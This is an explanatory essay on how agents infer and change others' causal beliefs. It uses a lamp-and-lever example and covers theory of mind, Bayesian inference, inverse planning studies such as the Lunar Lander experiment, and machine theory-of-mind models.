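# How Agents Model and Change Other Agents' Causal Beliefs

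## What does it mean to model another agent's causal beliefs?

A causal belief is a belief about what affects what, or how strongly, such as the belief that a switch controls a lamp or that higher interest rates slow hiring. It goes beyond the belief that two things tend to occur together. *The Emergence of Causal Curiosity from Prior Causal Belief Networks* (2026) describes causal beliefs as mental models that people use to explain what they have seen, predict what comes next and design interventions.

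What people do depends on their causal beliefs, right or wrong, so anyone who works with them, teaches them or competes against them has reason to model those beliefs. Doing so draws on what psychologists call theory of mind, the general ability to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. Here, the modeller is the agent that represents another agent's beliefs, and the target is that other agent. In the best-known test of theory of mind, the modeller is a child and the target is a doll, but the doll's belief is not causal.

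### Sally's marble and Ben's lamp

In the false-belief test, a child watches a doll named Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran this version in 1985. According to *Theory of Mind Deficit versus Faulty Procedural Memory in Autism Spectrum Disorders*, 85% of the typically developing children passed, at a mean age of four years and five months, while 80% of the autistic children failed, although their mean verbal mental age was a year higher than that.

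Children under four do not answer at random. They tend to name the place where the object really is, as *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* notes, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the same passage from consistently wrong to consistently right worldwide, typically in the preschool years. (Claims that infants already understand false beliefs remain contentious.)

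A child who passes the Sally-Anne test has attributed to Sally a belief about a fact, the marble's location. Everyone in the scene agrees on how marbles and baskets work, that objects stay where people leave them and that looking in the right container turns them up. Telling Sally that the marble is in the box would correct her mistake.

Two people, Ann and Ben, are in a room with a lamp, a lever and a button. Both can see that the lamp is off and that nobody has touched either control. Ann knows that the button lights the lamp, while Ben thinks the lever probably does. They agree about everything they can see, but they will act differently because they disagree about what would happen if someone pressed the button or pulled the lever.

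Ben's mistake also affects more situations than Sally's, including ones he may never have been in before. If the lamp comes on by itself, he will suspect that someone leaned on the lever. If a visitor asks how to get some light, he will point to the lever. People routinely extend causal beliefs to new cases. *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?* opens with someone who cannot find a hammer and picks up a brick, reasoning that it will do the job. People also attribute causal knowledge to one another on little evidence. *Young children's understanding of communication as causal influence* gives an example in which one person struggles to activate a toy, a second whispers to her, and she succeeds. An onlooker who did not hear the whisper can still conclude that the second person knew how the toy worked.

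### Causal models and interventions

A causal model has three parts: a set of variables, a graph of which ones directly affect which, and a rule for how each variable responds to its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill. The knob and the flame each take values from 0 (off) to 3 (high), the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done), and the remaining rules are multiplications:

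- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The equations give a high flame and well-done meat when the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left. It contains less information than the equations because an arrow from knob to gas level does not specify how much gas a given setting delivers.

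An intervention sets a variable from outside instead of letting its usual causes set it. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match, "Flame = 1" replaces the equation for Flame, and every other equation stays the same. The meat now comes out rare, and the gas level is still 3. A cook who sees a low flame on an ordinary evening can infer that the knob is at low, but the person with the kerosene can infer nothing about the knob from the flame, because the knob did not produce it. The effects of an intervention run forward along the arrows and never backward, which distinguishes a causal model from a table of correlations.

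A subjective causal model is the causal model that an agent believes. Its graph may differ from the true one, as when Ben draws an arrow from lever to lamp. It may also have the right arrows but the wrong probabilities, as when someone knows that the button works the lamp but thinks it fails half the time. Evidence alone may not lead two people to the same graph. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) describes a decision maker who combines a dataset with her own fixed graph to predict the effect of each action. Two people who had only seen the lever and the button operated together could share all their data and still disagree about which one to try.

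Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, give the attribution of such a model an exact meaning. They split the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, which the equations determine. A context $c$ is one setting of all the exogenous variables. The decision maker has a causal model $M$, a probability $p$ for each context and a utility $u$ for each complete outcome. If $o_M(A,c)$ is the outcome that $M$ yields when she takes action $A$ in context $c$, then she prefers $A$ to $B$ exactly when

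$$\sum_c p(c)\,u(o_M(A,c)) > \sum_c p(c)\,u(o_M(B,c)).$$

They prove that if her preferences over interventions obey certain axioms, some combination of $M$, $p$ and $u$ fits them, and they characterise when the causal model is unique. Attributing a causal belief is therefore a claim that can turn out false, since some patterns of choice fit no causal model. The lamp illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose Ben wants light and is indifferent between "pull the lever" and "pull the lever and also make sure the lamp is on". Then he must think that pulling the lever turns the lamp on. This exactness requires a complete ranking of interventions, including many conditional ones ("if the lamp is off, press the button, otherwise do nothing") that nobody will ask Ben about.

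Ben's error about the wiring behind the wall can be modelled as the same kind of error as Sally's, since the wiring is also a fact. If we add an exogenous variable for the wiring, with the values "lever" and "button", Ben's uncertainty about causes becomes uncertainty about the value of that variable. The distinction between Ben's kind of belief and Sally's therefore depends on which variables the modeller chose. It is still useful because the wiring stays the same on every occasion and affects what the controls do at every use, whereas learning the marble's location helps only until someone moves it again.

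### Bayes' rule

Ben is not certain about the lever, and a modeller is rarely certain about Ben. Both kinds of uncertainty call for a rule that tells an agent how to revise probabilities when evidence comes in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the form that suits reasoning from effects back to causes:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

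Here $H$ is a hypothesis and $E$ is the evidence. The prior, $P(H)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the likelihood, $P(E\mid H)$, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

The grill in the earlier example now has an unreliable igniter. A cook gives probability 0.1 to the gas bottle being empty. The grill never lights with an empty bottle, and with a full one the igniter fails on one press in five. She presses the igniter once and the grill doesn't light. The probability that the bottle is empty is now 0.1 × 1 divided by (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36. The failure was five times as likely with an empty bottle as with a full one, so the odds that the bottle is empty rose by a factor of five, from 1:9 to 5:9. An empty bottle is still the less likely explanation because it was so unlikely to begin with.

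The probability of A given B is easy to confuse with the probability of B given A, and the two can differ greatly. According to the encyclopedia's figures, 57% of the people who died in the United States in 2000 were 75 or older, but only about 8% of the people aged 75 or older died that year.

The hypothesis $H$ can be a causal model. "The lever lights the lamp" and "the button lights the lamp" are two such hypotheses, and each assigns a probability to whatever Ben might see. A modeller can also apply the rule to Ben's beliefs, with "Ben believes the lever lights the lamp" as the hypothesis and Ben's behaviour as the evidence.

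### Why a good forecast is not enough

An observer can predict what someone will do without modelling their beliefs. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of Harold, who usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot in the morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace predicts that he will walk north, which is the correct answer to a false-belief test. She could have reasoned that seeing the truck gave Harold a belief about where it is, and that this belief and his desire for lunch will lead him north. But she could also have noticed over the months that Harold goes to the last place he saw the truck, and made the same prediction without considering what he believes.

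The two routes give different results when Grace wants to change what Harold does. Suppose he uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. His choice of door is then an excellent predictor of where he will eat, but Grace can't change where he eats by changing which door he uses. If she talks him into leaving by the south door, he will still turn round and head north, because his belief hasn't changed. Telling him to look out of the south window works, because he will see the truck. The two routes also differ when something new happens. Grace may know from experience how Harold reacts to an empty lot, but not what he would do if he found his grandmother there.

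The same gap exists for causal beliefs. Suppose Ben has pulled the lever on ten evenings in a row. He may believe that it lights the lamp, he may pull it only because it is nearer to his chair, or he may pull it out of habit, which Ho and colleagues define as choosing an action because it has brought reward before, with no representation of what it will lead to. All three explanations predict the eleventh evening equally well. But if Ben is asked to make sure that nobody lights the lamp during a film, he will guard the lever if he believes that it lights the lamp. Knowing only that he pulled the lever on ten evenings gives us no basis for predicting what he will do.

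Ho and colleagues think that people still rely on regularities and habit for much of daily life, and use a causal model of the other person when the situation is new. It is less clear where that model comes from. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that theory of mind should help most in rare situations, but acknowledges that if people build their theory of mind from observation, it is an open question how it makes up for observations they lack.

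### Three models that are easy to confuse

There are three different models in the room with the lamp.

One is **Ben's model of the lamp**, in which the lever probably lights the lamp. This is his subjective causal model of the world.

Another model is **Ann's causal model of Ben's mind**. Its variables are what Ben sees, believes, wants and does, and its arrows run from seeing to believing and from belief and desire to action. Wu, Schulz and Saxe, in *How to Change a Mind*, point out that if theory of mind is a causal theory, people should be able to use it to plan interventions on each other. They infer that getting someone to act requires supplying both the belief and the desire, whereas removing either should be enough to stop them.

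A model can treat an agent's beliefs as causes of its actions without attributing any causal beliefs to the agent. In *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) showed 41 people animations of a player hunting for keys hidden in boxes, and asked them to rank statements about what the player believed. The researchers then scored each statement by its causal relevance, which is roughly how much the player's moves would have changed had the belief been different. That score correlated with the human rankings at 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the statement's probability of being true. (The researchers tuned their weights to these same rankings, so the correlations measure fit to this data rather than prediction of new data.) The participants were apparently treating the player's beliefs as causes, but those beliefs, like Sally's, were about where objects were.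 No player in the experiment held a false causal belief, such as that red keys open blue doors.

The remaining one is **Ben's model of Ann**. Ben can learn something about the lamp from seeing Ann reach for the button if he thinks she knows the room well, but not if he thinks she is dusting. Cuzzolin cites work on people and machines for the claim that mutual understanding requires at least second-order models, in which one party represents how the other sees it. This nesting can continue indefinitely, but it becomes more demanding.

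Confusing these models produces recognisable errors. A three-year-old who answers "the box" has substituted her own view of the world for Sally's. Ann would make a similar mistake about causal beliefs if she imagined herself in Ben's place, wanting light, and concluded that he will press the button. Imagining oneself in another's place works only if one also adopts the other's causal beliefs.

### The lamp as a decision problem

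To derive a definite prediction from a belief, the modeller needs to specify what Ben can do and what he wants. The usual format has four parts. **States** are the ways the world can be. **Actions** are what the agent can do. The **dynamics** are the rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action. **Rewards** are numbers for how good each result is for the agent. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history, the model is a Markov decision process.

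Sally is wrong about the state of the world. Ying and colleagues' key game also concerns beliefs about the state, which the player is uncertain about, while the dynamics are not in dispute. Ben is wrong about the dynamics, or how the state changes, so a modeller has to give him dynamics of his own.

For the lamp, the states are "off" and "on", and each attempt starts with the lamp off. Ben can pull the lever, press the button or do nothing. He gets a reward of 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it does not. Operating the true cause lights the lamp with probability 0.9. Otherwise the lamp lights with probability 0.1, perhaps through a loose contact. Ben gives probability 0.8 to the lever being the cause and 0.2 to the button. His expected reward for each action is the average over these two possibilities, weighted by his belief.

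| Ben's action | Chance of light if the lever is the cause | Chance of light if the button is the cause | Chance by Ben's lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| Press the button | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

So when Ben wants light, he pulls the lever. Ann can predict that choice only by using his column of the table. To predict what happens next, she has to switch to the true dynamics, where the button is the cause and pulling the lever leaves the lamp dark nine times out of ten. Ben expects a reward of 0.74 but gets 0.1 on average, while pressing the button would have given him 0.9.

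The prediction depends on the set-up, which limits what an observer can infer about Ben's belief from his action. Ben may operate only one control per attempt. If he could use both at once, he would, and he would expect light with probability 0.9 whatever he believed about the wiring. Even with one control per attempt, if he always picks the better option, he pulls the lever whenever he gives it a probability above 0.5 of being the cause, so his choice doesn't distinguish a belief of 0.55 from one of 0.8. Ying and colleagues use a softer rule, on which an agent usually takes the easier route to its goal but sometimes errs, and errs more often when the options are close. Rewards can also hide a belief. If the lever is so stiff that pulling it reduces his reward by 0.5, it is worth 0.24 to him against 0.26 for the button, and he presses the button while still thinking that the lever is four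 times as likely to be the cause.

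## How can an agent infer another's causal beliefs from behaviour?

Actions that look like mistakes may be nearly optimal given the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect. If Ben pulls the lever while the lamp stays dark, he may be careless, but he may also be acting sensibly on a belief that the lever works. A modeller can therefore work backwards from the observed actions to the causal beliefs that would make them reasonable.

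Working backwards requires a rule that links beliefs to actions and leaves room for slips. If the modeller assumed that Ben always takes the best option, a single stray press of the button would rule out every belief that favours the lever. Researchers therefore often use a softer rule, on which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. The size of the rewards now matters, because larger differences make Ben more reliable. Suppose that light is worth 5 to him and that the modeller considers three things he might believe:

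| What Ben might believe | Pulls the lever | Presses the button | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lever lights the lamp | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| The button lights the lamp | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 |
| It could equally be either | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 |

In the first row, pulling the lever is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to Ben and the other two actions are worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 each, so he pulls with probability $e^{4.5}/(e^{4.5}+2e^{0.5})$, or 0.965. If the modeller starts by giving each belief a probability of one third, Bayes' rule raises the first to 0.66 after one pull, 0.81 after two and 0.90 after three. The belief in the button drops to about 0.01 after a single pull. An undecided Ben takes longer to rule out because he would pull the lever nearly half the time anyway. (The calculation assumes that Ben's belief stays the same between pulls, though a lamp that stays dark ought to make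 him doubt the lever.)

Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015) applied this kind of inference to learners. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes their work as inferring students' mistaken beliefs in settings such as educational games, and using the result to generate personalised hints and feedback. Rafferty and colleagues' method chooses from a discrete set of candidate models, as the lamp example does, so a teacher can see directly which misunderstanding it has picked. But if a student's misunderstanding is not in the set, the method can only pick the candidate that fits best.

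### Fitting the target's dynamics

Reddy and colleagues wanted to estimate continuous features of the dynamics a user believes in, such as the strength of gravity, from tasks that take many steps. In these tasks an action's reward depends on the states it leads to, whereas in the lamp problem the reward is immediate. The user therefore chooses actions based on the states she expects, which may differ from the states that follow.

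Write $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability, in the user's opinion, that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value she puts on taking that action, counting everything that comes after. Her policy, meaning the probability of each action in each state, has the same form as Ben's:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}$$

The soft Bellman equation connects these values to her dynamics:

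$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the step, $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. $V$ behaves like a softened maximum of the action values. If Ben is sure of the lever, the three actions are worth 4.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and $V$ is 4.54, slightly more than the best action's value.

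The algorithm then searches for the dynamics that make the recorded actions most probable. Over $n$ training tasks, with $D_i$ holding the states and actions from task $i$, it minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_i(a\mid s)$$

subject to the constraint that every $Q_i$ satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Without the constraint, the algorithm could choose whatever values fit the actions best, and those values would reveal nothing about what the user thinks her actions do. Each task has its own $Q_i$ because its rewards differ, but all the tasks share one $T$ because they share a user. The researchers have to know the rewards in the training tasks. They say that the algorithm can in principle do without this knowledge, but that the right dynamics then usually become too hard to find.

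A user's beliefs about dynamics can't be learned in the usual way, by fitting a model to recorded triples of state, action and next state, because the recorded next states show only what the world did. The next state she expected may never have occurred, and the only evidence of it is her choice of action. In practice, Reddy and colleagues replace the strict constraint with a penalty for squared violations and, when the states are continuous, check the constraint only on a random sample of states.

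Once the system has an estimate of $T$, it can help the user. When she takes action $a^h_t$, the system works out where she expects it to lead and carries out the action that comes closest to leading there in reality:

$$a_t=\arg\min_a D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^h_t)\,\|\,T^{\mathrm{real}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a)\bigr)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. Suppose Ben is sure that the lever controls the lamp, and he pulls it expecting light with probability 0.9. Pressing the button actually gives light with probability 0.9, so its divergence from what he expects is 0. Pulling the lever or doing nothing gives light with probability 0.1, a divergence of 1.76. The system therefore presses the button for him, without needing to know why he wants the light. This also hides his mistake,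 because the lamp comes on when he pulls the lever and he has no reason to stop believing that the lever controls it.

The first tests used simulated users whose beliefs the researchers had set. One user moved around a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled controls, so that "left" might mean down. The algorithm estimated this user's beliefs more accurately when the scrambling was the same everywhere than when it varied across the grid, and its estimates improved with more training tasks. Another user steered a weight as though inertia did not exist, so the weight swung back and forth around its target or flew out of bounds. The algorithm correctly inferred that this user believed the weight would stop as soon as the push did.

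### The Lunar Lander study

The study with people used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. After a short practice, twelve participants each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. The landing site could be in any of nine places, and Reddy and colleagues treated each place as a separate task. They used five unassisted rounds per site from each player. They then drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, which include engine power and game speed, and estimated which settings would have made the players' choices most sensible.

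The recovered model had a slower game speed than the real game, and speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. In a slower game the forces are weaker and the craft moves more gently. A player who expected that would brake too late in the real game, and the participants did crash often.

With help they landed successfully more often and crashed less often. The effect was large and consistent, with F(1,11) = 109.58 for the success rate and 126.33 for the crash rate (both p < 0.0001). For twelve people, that works out to an average improvement about three times the standard deviation of the improvements. Assisted players averaged 84 actions a minute against 18 without help, and this quicker switching between thrusters let them steady the craft. Average speed fell by 30%. The participants also rated their agreement with statements about the game from 1 to 7:

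| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| "My actions were carried out" | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Players felt they understood the physics better, although they now interacted with it through the system.

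This early result from a small study is better evidence that the help works than that the players held the belief. Reddy and colleagues could not compare the recovered model with what participants really thought, so they took the success of the help as a sign that the model was accurate. But the help also slowed the craft, which might make landing easier for anyone, and they did not compare it with another way of slowing the craft. Slow reactions could also make people play as if the game were slower than it is. The researchers raise another possibility, that people know the real dynamics but use a simpler version because the real ones are too hard to plan with. They also did not find different beliefs in different people, since a model fitted to each participant's own play came out the same as the one fitted to the earlier participants.

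### When the rewards are unknown too

The researchers knew the *Lunar Lander* players' goal, but someone watching an animal look for food doesn't know how much it dislikes walking. Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, aims to infer both what an agent assumes about a task and what it finds rewarding. It assumes that the agent acts rationally given its own model of the task, which may be wrong.

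In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated an animal that forages at two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and the box's colour is an unreliable sign of whether it holds food. The animal gains a reward of 1 for finding food, and loses 0.3 for opening a box and 0.2 for each step of travel.

The animal needs a belief of Sally's kind, about whether a box contains food right now, and one of Ben's kind, about how food comes and goes. The second belief affects the first. In one box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step when the box was empty, and vanished with probability 0.05 when it was not. The simulated animal assumed 0.2 and 0.1. Without the colour hints, it would estimate the chance of food three steps after emptying the box at 0.44, when the true chance was 0.37. An observer who thought the animal knew the true rates might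 conclude that it cared unusually little about the effort of opening boxes, when it was actually wrong about how fast they refill.

The animal's changing belief about the food can't be observed directly, so the method alternates between two steps. It uses the current guess at the animal's assumptions to estimate that belief at each moment, then adjusts the guess to make the animal's actions more probable. Wu and colleagues report recovering both the animal's wrong assumptions and its rewards.

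In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended the method to continuous movement. A "firefly" flashes briefly on the ground in virtual reality, and the agent has to stop near the spot where it appeared. The agent can judge its own movement only from the flow of the ground texture. The researchers first trained one artificial agent to act well under any setting of the task's parameters, so they could test a hypothesis about the target agent by changing an input instead of training a new agent. They then searched for the parameter values that best explained the target agent's movements, and from 500 trials they recovered values close to the true ones.

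Unlike the *Lunar Lander* study, this work doesn't require the modeller to know the rewards. But the method assumes that targets act rationally according to their own models, which was true of the simulated agents in both experiments but may not be true of real animals.

### Beliefs trade off against goals

Inferring beliefs and rewards together is risky because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Ben might be sure that the lever lights the lamp and value light at 5. Or he might know that the button lights it, not care about the light, and get 4 from the pleasure of pulling a lever. In both cases he pulls the lever with probability 0.965 and does each of the other two things with probability 0.018, so watching him for more evenings can't distinguish them. The same probabilities also fit a Ben who values darkness at 5 and thinks the lamp will probably come on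 unless he pulls the lever.

A second task can help show whether Ben pulls the lever because he thinks it lights the lamp or because he just likes levers. If someone pays him to keep the lamp dark, he will pull the lever less than one time in a hundred if he thinks it lights the lamp, but will go on pulling it if he just likes levers. But the modeller has to be sure that the payment changed what Ben wants.

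Even when the modeller knows the reward, a single task leaves the dynamics open. Reddy and colleagues point out that a user's actions on one task fit the belief that every action leads straight to the best possible next state. They offer two remedies. One is to record several tasks, so that a single set of dynamics has to explain them all. The other is to assume that the user's dynamics resemble the real ones:

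$$T(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{a'}T^{\mathrm{real}}(s'\mid s,a')\,f(a'\mid s,a)$$

Here $f(a'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that a user who takes action $a$ in state $s$ wants the effect that $a'$ really has. Under this assumption, Ben could be wrong about which control lights the lamp, but could not believe that the lever opens a window. In the grid simulations, the assumption helped in some cases when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere, and had mixed effects when the scrambling varied. The researchers also tried a variant of an earlier algorithm that learns rewards and dynamics at the same time, which did better than chance but much worse than first learning the dynamics on tasks with known rewards.

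Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved the more general result that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. They assume the observer knows the environment and the target's entire policy $\pi$, so further observation would teach it nothing. They divide the target into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the target's biases and limitations, including false beliefs. The observer must find a pair for which $p(R)=\pi$. For any policy, every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward.

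The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things no better, since some of the simplest explanations are useless:

- Ben would act this way whatever he wanted.
- Ben always does what is most rewarding at that moment, and what he finds rewarding is whatever he does.
- Ben always does what is least rewarding at that moment, and he dislikes whatever he does.

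A short program can build each of these explanations from the policy, and no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it must generate. A realistic account of a person is longer because it has to describe their actual biases. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also gives an account of similar complexity with the opposite goals. These claims depend partly on the choice of programming language, because simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program. One could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. The paper claims the result only for reasonable languages, and it concedes that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

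Inferring beliefs from behaviour therefore requires assumptions about rewards or planning that observation cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and infer that people must share such assumptions. Reddy and colleagues assume known rewards and near-optimal planning, while inverse rational control assumes rational planning and a restricted family of possible rewards and dynamics. These assumptions make the problem solvable, but if they are wrong, the method can wrongly attribute a false belief to the agent. For example, if Ben pulls the lever purely out of habit, either method would infer that he has a belief about what the lever does.

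### Numbers and graphs

The methods so far estimate only a few parameters, in a model whose variables the researchers chose. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for the dynamics in continuous tasks, and they say using more would require a better way to rule out spurious solutions. Wu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about the parameter values.

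An algorithm can sometimes infer which arrows an agent's causal graph contains by estimating numbers. The simulated user who ignored inertia had a different causal graph from the true one. In reality, pressing a key changed the weight's velocity, and velocity carried over from one moment to the next. The user thought that the key changed the position directly and that nothing carried over. The algorithm found this by estimating a coefficient for each possible arrow, with zero meaning no arrow, but it could do so only because the researchers had listed the possible arrows beforehand.

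Such lists grow quickly. Three variables allow 25 different graphs without loops, four allow 543 and five allow 29,281. A target may also believe in a variable that the modeller never thought of, as Ben would if he thought the lamp worked only when the neighbours' lights were off. The *Lunar Lander* study's list was also limited, because its 100 candidates were all settings of the game's own physics. A player who had confused the left and right thrusters would probably have matched none of them, and the confusion would have appeared in the fit as a mistake about speed or engine power. Different graphs can also lead to the same actions. Ben will behave the same way whether he thinks the lever works directly or through a relay, until he gets a chance to tamper with the relay.

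### Predicting behaviour without the target's dynamics

Another approach leaves out the target's dynamics. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduces ToMnet, a neural network that learns to predict agents' behaviour by watching many of them, without being given a theory of how agents plan. One part of the network summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, another summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third combines both summaries with the present state to predict the agent's next action.

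ToMnet passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. An artificial agent in a grid maze saw the object it wanted, but had to go somewhere else first, and sometimes the objects swapped places in the meantime. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet predicted that the agent would act as if the objects had not moved. It did so even when its training had included no swaps, although it never learned a sharp boundary between what an agent could and could not see.

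This version of ToMnet predicted actions but could not report beliefs. To add this ability, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to state where they thought the objects were, then trained ToMnet to predict those statements. They acknowledge that this probably won't scale, since outside a simulation nobody has direct access to other agents' beliefs. The stated beliefs were also a separate readout from the same memory the agents used to act, so they played no part in causing the agents' actions.

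All these beliefs, like Sally's, were about locations. ToMnet has no component for what an agent thinks its actions do, so a researcher cannot alter that component to predict how Ben would act if he came to believe the button works. ToMnet might still predict Ben well if its training included enough people who shared his mistake. In the simplest experiments, where agents moved at random, it best predicted agents from the kind of population it had trained on.

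Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, tried to combine learning of this kind with beliefs that a researcher can edit. They simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places. Each pedestrian has preferences among the places and beliefs about which are open, though all of them are. A network estimates both from earlier walks and has to predict the destination from those estimates and the path so far. A researcher can mark a café as closed in the pedestrian's estimated beliefs and see how the prediction changes.

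Requiring the network to predict through explicit beliefs and desires did not make its predictions worse. When pedestrians were halfway along their path and had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, it named the right destination 34.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a network trained on the same labels without this restriction.

Editing the desires worked well. Giving a pedestrian a hand-made preference for one category of place raised the predicted probability of going there by about 0.34 on average. Editing the beliefs had much less effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. The network was also poor at finding false beliefs, with an F1 score of 33.3%. (F1 is high only if a system finds most of the false beliefs and raises few false alarms.) Removing the belief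 component changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point. When the simulated pedestrians were given the edited beliefs and chose again, the network's first guess matched the new destination in only 6% to 9% of cases. Doering and colleagues partly blame the small number of false beliefs in their main simulation. Unlike ToMnet, their system gives a modeller beliefs to edit, but these are still beliefs about facts and not about dynamics.

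### What a capable agent must know

There are proofs that a sufficiently capable target must have a causal model. Without such a proof, a modeller might doubt that a target has one, since habit can explain much behaviour.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that keeps performing well across a large enough set of changes in conditions must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its training or architecture. With the lamp, for example, if people always operate the lever and the button together, someone who knows only that pulling the lever goes with light will do perfectly well. But if a repairman disconnects one of the controls, only someone who knows which control does what can be relied on to keep getting light.

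In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals rather than the conditions it faces. They prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy can be used to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The proof assumes a finite, fully observable world and an agent that does not randomise. The result does not extend to myopic agents, which look only one step ahead and can be optimal without having learned these probabilities.

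The 2025 result is about predictions of what follows each action, which contain less information than a full causal graph. For example, an agent could know exactly how often pressing the button turns on the light without knowing about the relay between them. Richens and colleagues suggest that different kinds of competence require different amounts of causal knowledge.

They also give an algorithm for extracting the model from the policy, and suggest using it to debug agents that take goals written in a formal language. The lamp example shows how choices between goals can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent gets ten presses of the button, each starting with the lamp off, and must choose between the goals "the lamp lights more than $k$ times" and "the lamp lights at most $k$ times". An agent that knows the button works nine times in ten chooses "more than" when $k$ is 8, since that has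 a probability of 0.74. When $k$ is 9, it switches to "at most", which has a probability of 0.65. The value of $k$ at which it switches gives a rough estimate of the 0.9 probability, and more presses would give a more precise one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable worlds and to agents that randomise, although the model reconstructed from a randomising agent is less accurate. The paper also proves that agents less general than the original result required contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

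These theorems assume that the agent succeeds, which is why the recovered model reflects the true dynamics. If a target does well at nearly everything, the modeller can therefore take the true dynamics as a first guess at what it believes. That guess may be wrong for Ben. If he thinks the button does nothing and is offered the same choices, he would switch from "more than" to "at most" when $k$ reaches 1, because he expects light only one time in ten whatever he does. His switching point would reveal this belief rather than how the lamp works. Richens and colleagues remark that changing one of their definitions would recover something like this subjective model. It would still require a target who will pursue whatever goal the modeller sets, and most people whose beliefs we want to know have their own goals.

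## What do people conclude about causes from watching someone act?

Ben can also watch Ann, and what he sees her do may change his mind about the lamp. He gets evidence from the lamp itself and, if he thinks she had a reason for what she did, from her choice of action.

### What the lamp can teach Ben

Ben still gives the lever a 0.8 probability of being the cause and the button 0.2, and the true cause still lights the lamp nine times in ten. We assume that he sees everything Ann does and, for now, that he infers nothing from her choice of action. We discuss hidden actions later, along with deception.

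Suppose Ann pulls the lever and presses the button together, and the lamp lights. The probability of that outcome was 0.9 under both of Ben's hypotheses, so his beliefs in them stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Repeating the same action would not teach him anything about the wiring either.

If she presses the button alone and the lamp lights, he learns a good deal, because he thought this would be unlikely if the lever were the cause:

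$$P(\text{button}\mid\text{light})=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.1}\approx 0.69$$

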